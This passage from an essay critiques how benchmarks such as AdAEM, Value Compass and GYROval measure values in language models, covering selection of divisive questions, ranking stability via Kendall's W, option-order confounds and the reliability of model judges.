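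The researchers show this comparison in charts and don't give a figure for the spread between models, so the size of the gain is unclear. Two graduate students rated 50 pairs of old and new questions on a scale from 1 to 3. The new questions averaged 2.47 for controversy, up from 1.88 for the old ones, and 2.46 for drawing out values, up from 1.87. These ratings support the claim that the new questions are more divisive, but they don't measure how far apart the models' answers are.

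An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025), reported a similar result for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The four models had nearly the same scores on Schwartz's values in a static test, but their scores differed noticeably on questions generated to make models disagree and express their values clearly. This comparison also appears only as a chart.

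The generator comes from *Raising the Bar* (2024), which builds on computerised adaptive testing. In an adaptive test, the program chooses each question to give as much information as possible about the respondent, in the sense used in item response theory. Yao and colleagues rerun their generator whenever a new model appears, which keeps the questions difficult but makes scores harder to compare over time. If a company's next model scores lower on benevolence, the cause may be a change in the model or in the questions. Including a fixed set of questions in every round would help to distinguish the two.

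A test isn't necessarily more accurate because it shows the expected differences between models. Assistants from different countries may learn from much of the same text, and their developers may want similar behaviour. Yet both teams treat similar scores as a sign that a test has failed. Yao and colleagues find it suspicious that a Chinese model shares the values of an American one, and Duan and colleagues call it counterintuitive that GLM-4 and GPT-4 give hedonism equal weight.

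### Dilemmas with two legitimate answers

Didenko and colleagues wrote the questions in GYROval, published in September 2026, to leave room for disagreement, but did not keep only those on which models disagreed. Each of the 224 items describes a situation and two legitimate courses of action, and the model has to choose one. The items cover every combination of seven topics, four roles and eight aspects of cultural values. Depending on the role, the model gives advice, acts as an agent, chooses on somebody's behalf or judges another person's behaviour.

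GYROval measures cultural orientation on the two Inglehart–Welzel axes from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from sacred to secular, and the other from obedient to emancipative, which covers autonomy, choice, equality and voice. A model's score is the share of its answers at the secular or emancipative end. The twenty models' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, which shows that dilemmas can avoid the ceiling. However, these scores can't be converted into Schwartz's values, so they don't show whether assistants differ in benevolence.

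Didenko and colleagues then tested whether the models kept their order when the conditions changed. They used Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings. Let $n$ models be ranked under $m$ conditions, and let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks, with $\bar{R}$ the average of these sums. If there are no ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)} .$$

If all conditions rank the models in the same order, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. Suppose three conditions rank four models in the orders A, B, C, D; A, C, B, D; and B, A, C, D. The rank sums are then 4, 6, 8 and 12, and W is 0.78.

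Random rankings under $m$ conditions have an average W of $1/m$, so a W of 0.5 is no better than chance for two conditions but well above it for seven. The average rank correlation between conditions, $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$, is therefore easier to compare across the rows of the table than W. Each cell gives the obedient–emancipative axis first and the sacred–secular axis second.

| What changed | Conditions | Models | W | W expected by chance | Average rank correlation |
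|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.74; 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.65; 0.35 |
| Topic | 7 | 20 | 0.65; 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.59; 0.41 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 2 | 11 | 0.95; 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90; 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.98; 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97; 0.99 |

Every W is clearly above chance. Temperature and language barely changed the order of the models, and the role changed it most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis. The average share of secular or emancipative answers also depended on the role. It was 0.80 when the models judged another person's behaviour and 0.57 when they acted as agents.

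The correlations between topics look low partly because each topic has only 16 items per axis. To estimate this effect, Didenko and colleagues moved items between topics and recalculated the correlations. The average correlation was 0.69 on the emancipative axis and 0.44 on the sacred–secular one, not far above the original 0.59 and 0.41. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from having few items, and the rest from differences between the topics. The standard formula for lengthening a test suggests that a score over all seven topics would have a reliability of about 0.91 on the first axis and 0.83 on the second.

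The order of the options raises a more serious doubt. In the 141 items where an audit could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second 129 times. The main experiment never swapped the options. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role, topic and language, and its rank would look stable for a reason unrelated to values. A pilot found no substantial order effects, but the records don't give the number of items or models it covered. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test with both orders. They also used only one prompt template, so the values of W don't show whether the ranking would hold with a different one.

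A question with two defensible answers doesn't guarantee disagreement either. In a side experiment, four smaller open models disagreed on only 106 of the 225 items in the released file, which includes one duplicate.

### When disagreement decides which questions stay

AdAEM discards the questions on which models agree, so models give different answers to the remaining questions by construction. This disagreement is weak evidence that the models' values differ, because some of it would appear even among identical models.

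If nine models all have the same 90% chance of expressing security in an answer, three or more of them will leave it out by chance on about 5% of questions. A search through 10,000 questions would find about 530 of these, and the models would seem to disagree on them. If the models answered those questions again, an average of 0.9 of the nine would leave security out on each question.

Chance of this kind is probably a small problem for AdAEM's final scores. When Duan and colleagues sampled several answers from DeepSeek-V3 to each of 800 questions, the value labels overlapped by 86% on average. Random dissent would also mostly cancel out over 12,310 questions, because a different model would dissent each time. When the researchers split the questions into five random parts, the scores from the parts agreed well (alpha of 0.90), so the differences are consistent within this set of questions.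 But all five parts went through the same selection, so the split can't show whether the differences would appear on unselected questions.

Choosing questions because models disagree on them can make even consistent differences look larger than they are. If two assistants give the same answer to 95% of the questions people ask them, they would disagree on every question in a test built from the other 5%. Such a test can help a user find where the assistants differ, but it is misleading about how much they differ overall.

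All four models that Duan and colleagues used to compare their questions with static tests were also on the panel that chose the questions, which resembles testing a program on the data used to build it. They ranked 16 models in total, so at least seven were outside the panel of nine, but the comparison with static tests included none of these. They also asked o3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B a new question, about whether progressive teaching might undermine proven methods. The two models took different positions, in line with their tradition scores of 98.8 and 49.1. This is the right kind of check, but one example can't establish how well the scores predict answers in general.

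A better test would use three sets of questions: the general ones that started the search, the ones it selected, and new ones on the same topics, not filtered for disagreement. Models from outside the panel would answer all three sets, scored the same way. If these models differed more on the selected questions than on the general ones, the search's results would extend beyond the panel. If the models' ranking on the selected questions also predicted their ranking on the new ones, the differences would be more likely to reflect general priorities.

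### Opinions, knowledge and values

Two models with the same values could still disagree about campaign finance, because whether limits reduce the influence of wealth is partly a factual question and they may have learned different answers. Duan and colleagues also use newer models to produce newer topics, such as protests in Germany against arms shipments to Ukraine. A model whose training data ended earlier may give different reasons only because it has less information about the event.

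The results vary with the subject of the questions. GLM-4 gave security less weight in questions on technology and more in questions on philosophy and belief, while Mistral Large gave stimulation more weight in questions on belief. The researchers take this as evidence that their test detects how values shift with context. It could equally mean that a model's overall score depends on how many questions the search kept from each subject. Ranking the models separately within each subject and calculating W, as Didenko and colleagues did, would help decide between these readings.

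### The model that labels the answers

Open answers also need a judge, and the judge's mistakes can look like differences between models. If it detects benevolence more easily in warm, wordy prose, assistants that write that way will seem more benevolent. A judge that finds benevolence in nearly every answer would bring back the ceiling effect by giving all assistants a high score, however divisive the questions were. According to Yao and colleagues, strong commercial models are biased towards common values when they label answers, while small models trained for the task handle unfamiliar wording poorly. Their own platform uses the method from *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024), in which a large model identifies general concepts in an answer and a small one links them to specific values.

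*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports one way to check a model used as a judge. The study gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and 1,440 questions in which values conflict. GPT-4o wrote the conflict questions and judged the answers. On the questionnaire, GPT-4o's scores correlated with the models' own ratings at 0.874 on average. But the questionnaire items make the values fairly obvious, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o judges answers to conflicts. A correlation also can't detect an error that raises all the scores equally.

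AdAEM's experiment with instructions is a similar check, because it shows that the labels change when a model is told to emphasise a value. The differences between ordinary assistants are likely to be subtler. Duan and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the labels, or whether the 16 models keep the same ranking when a judge from another developer labels the answers.
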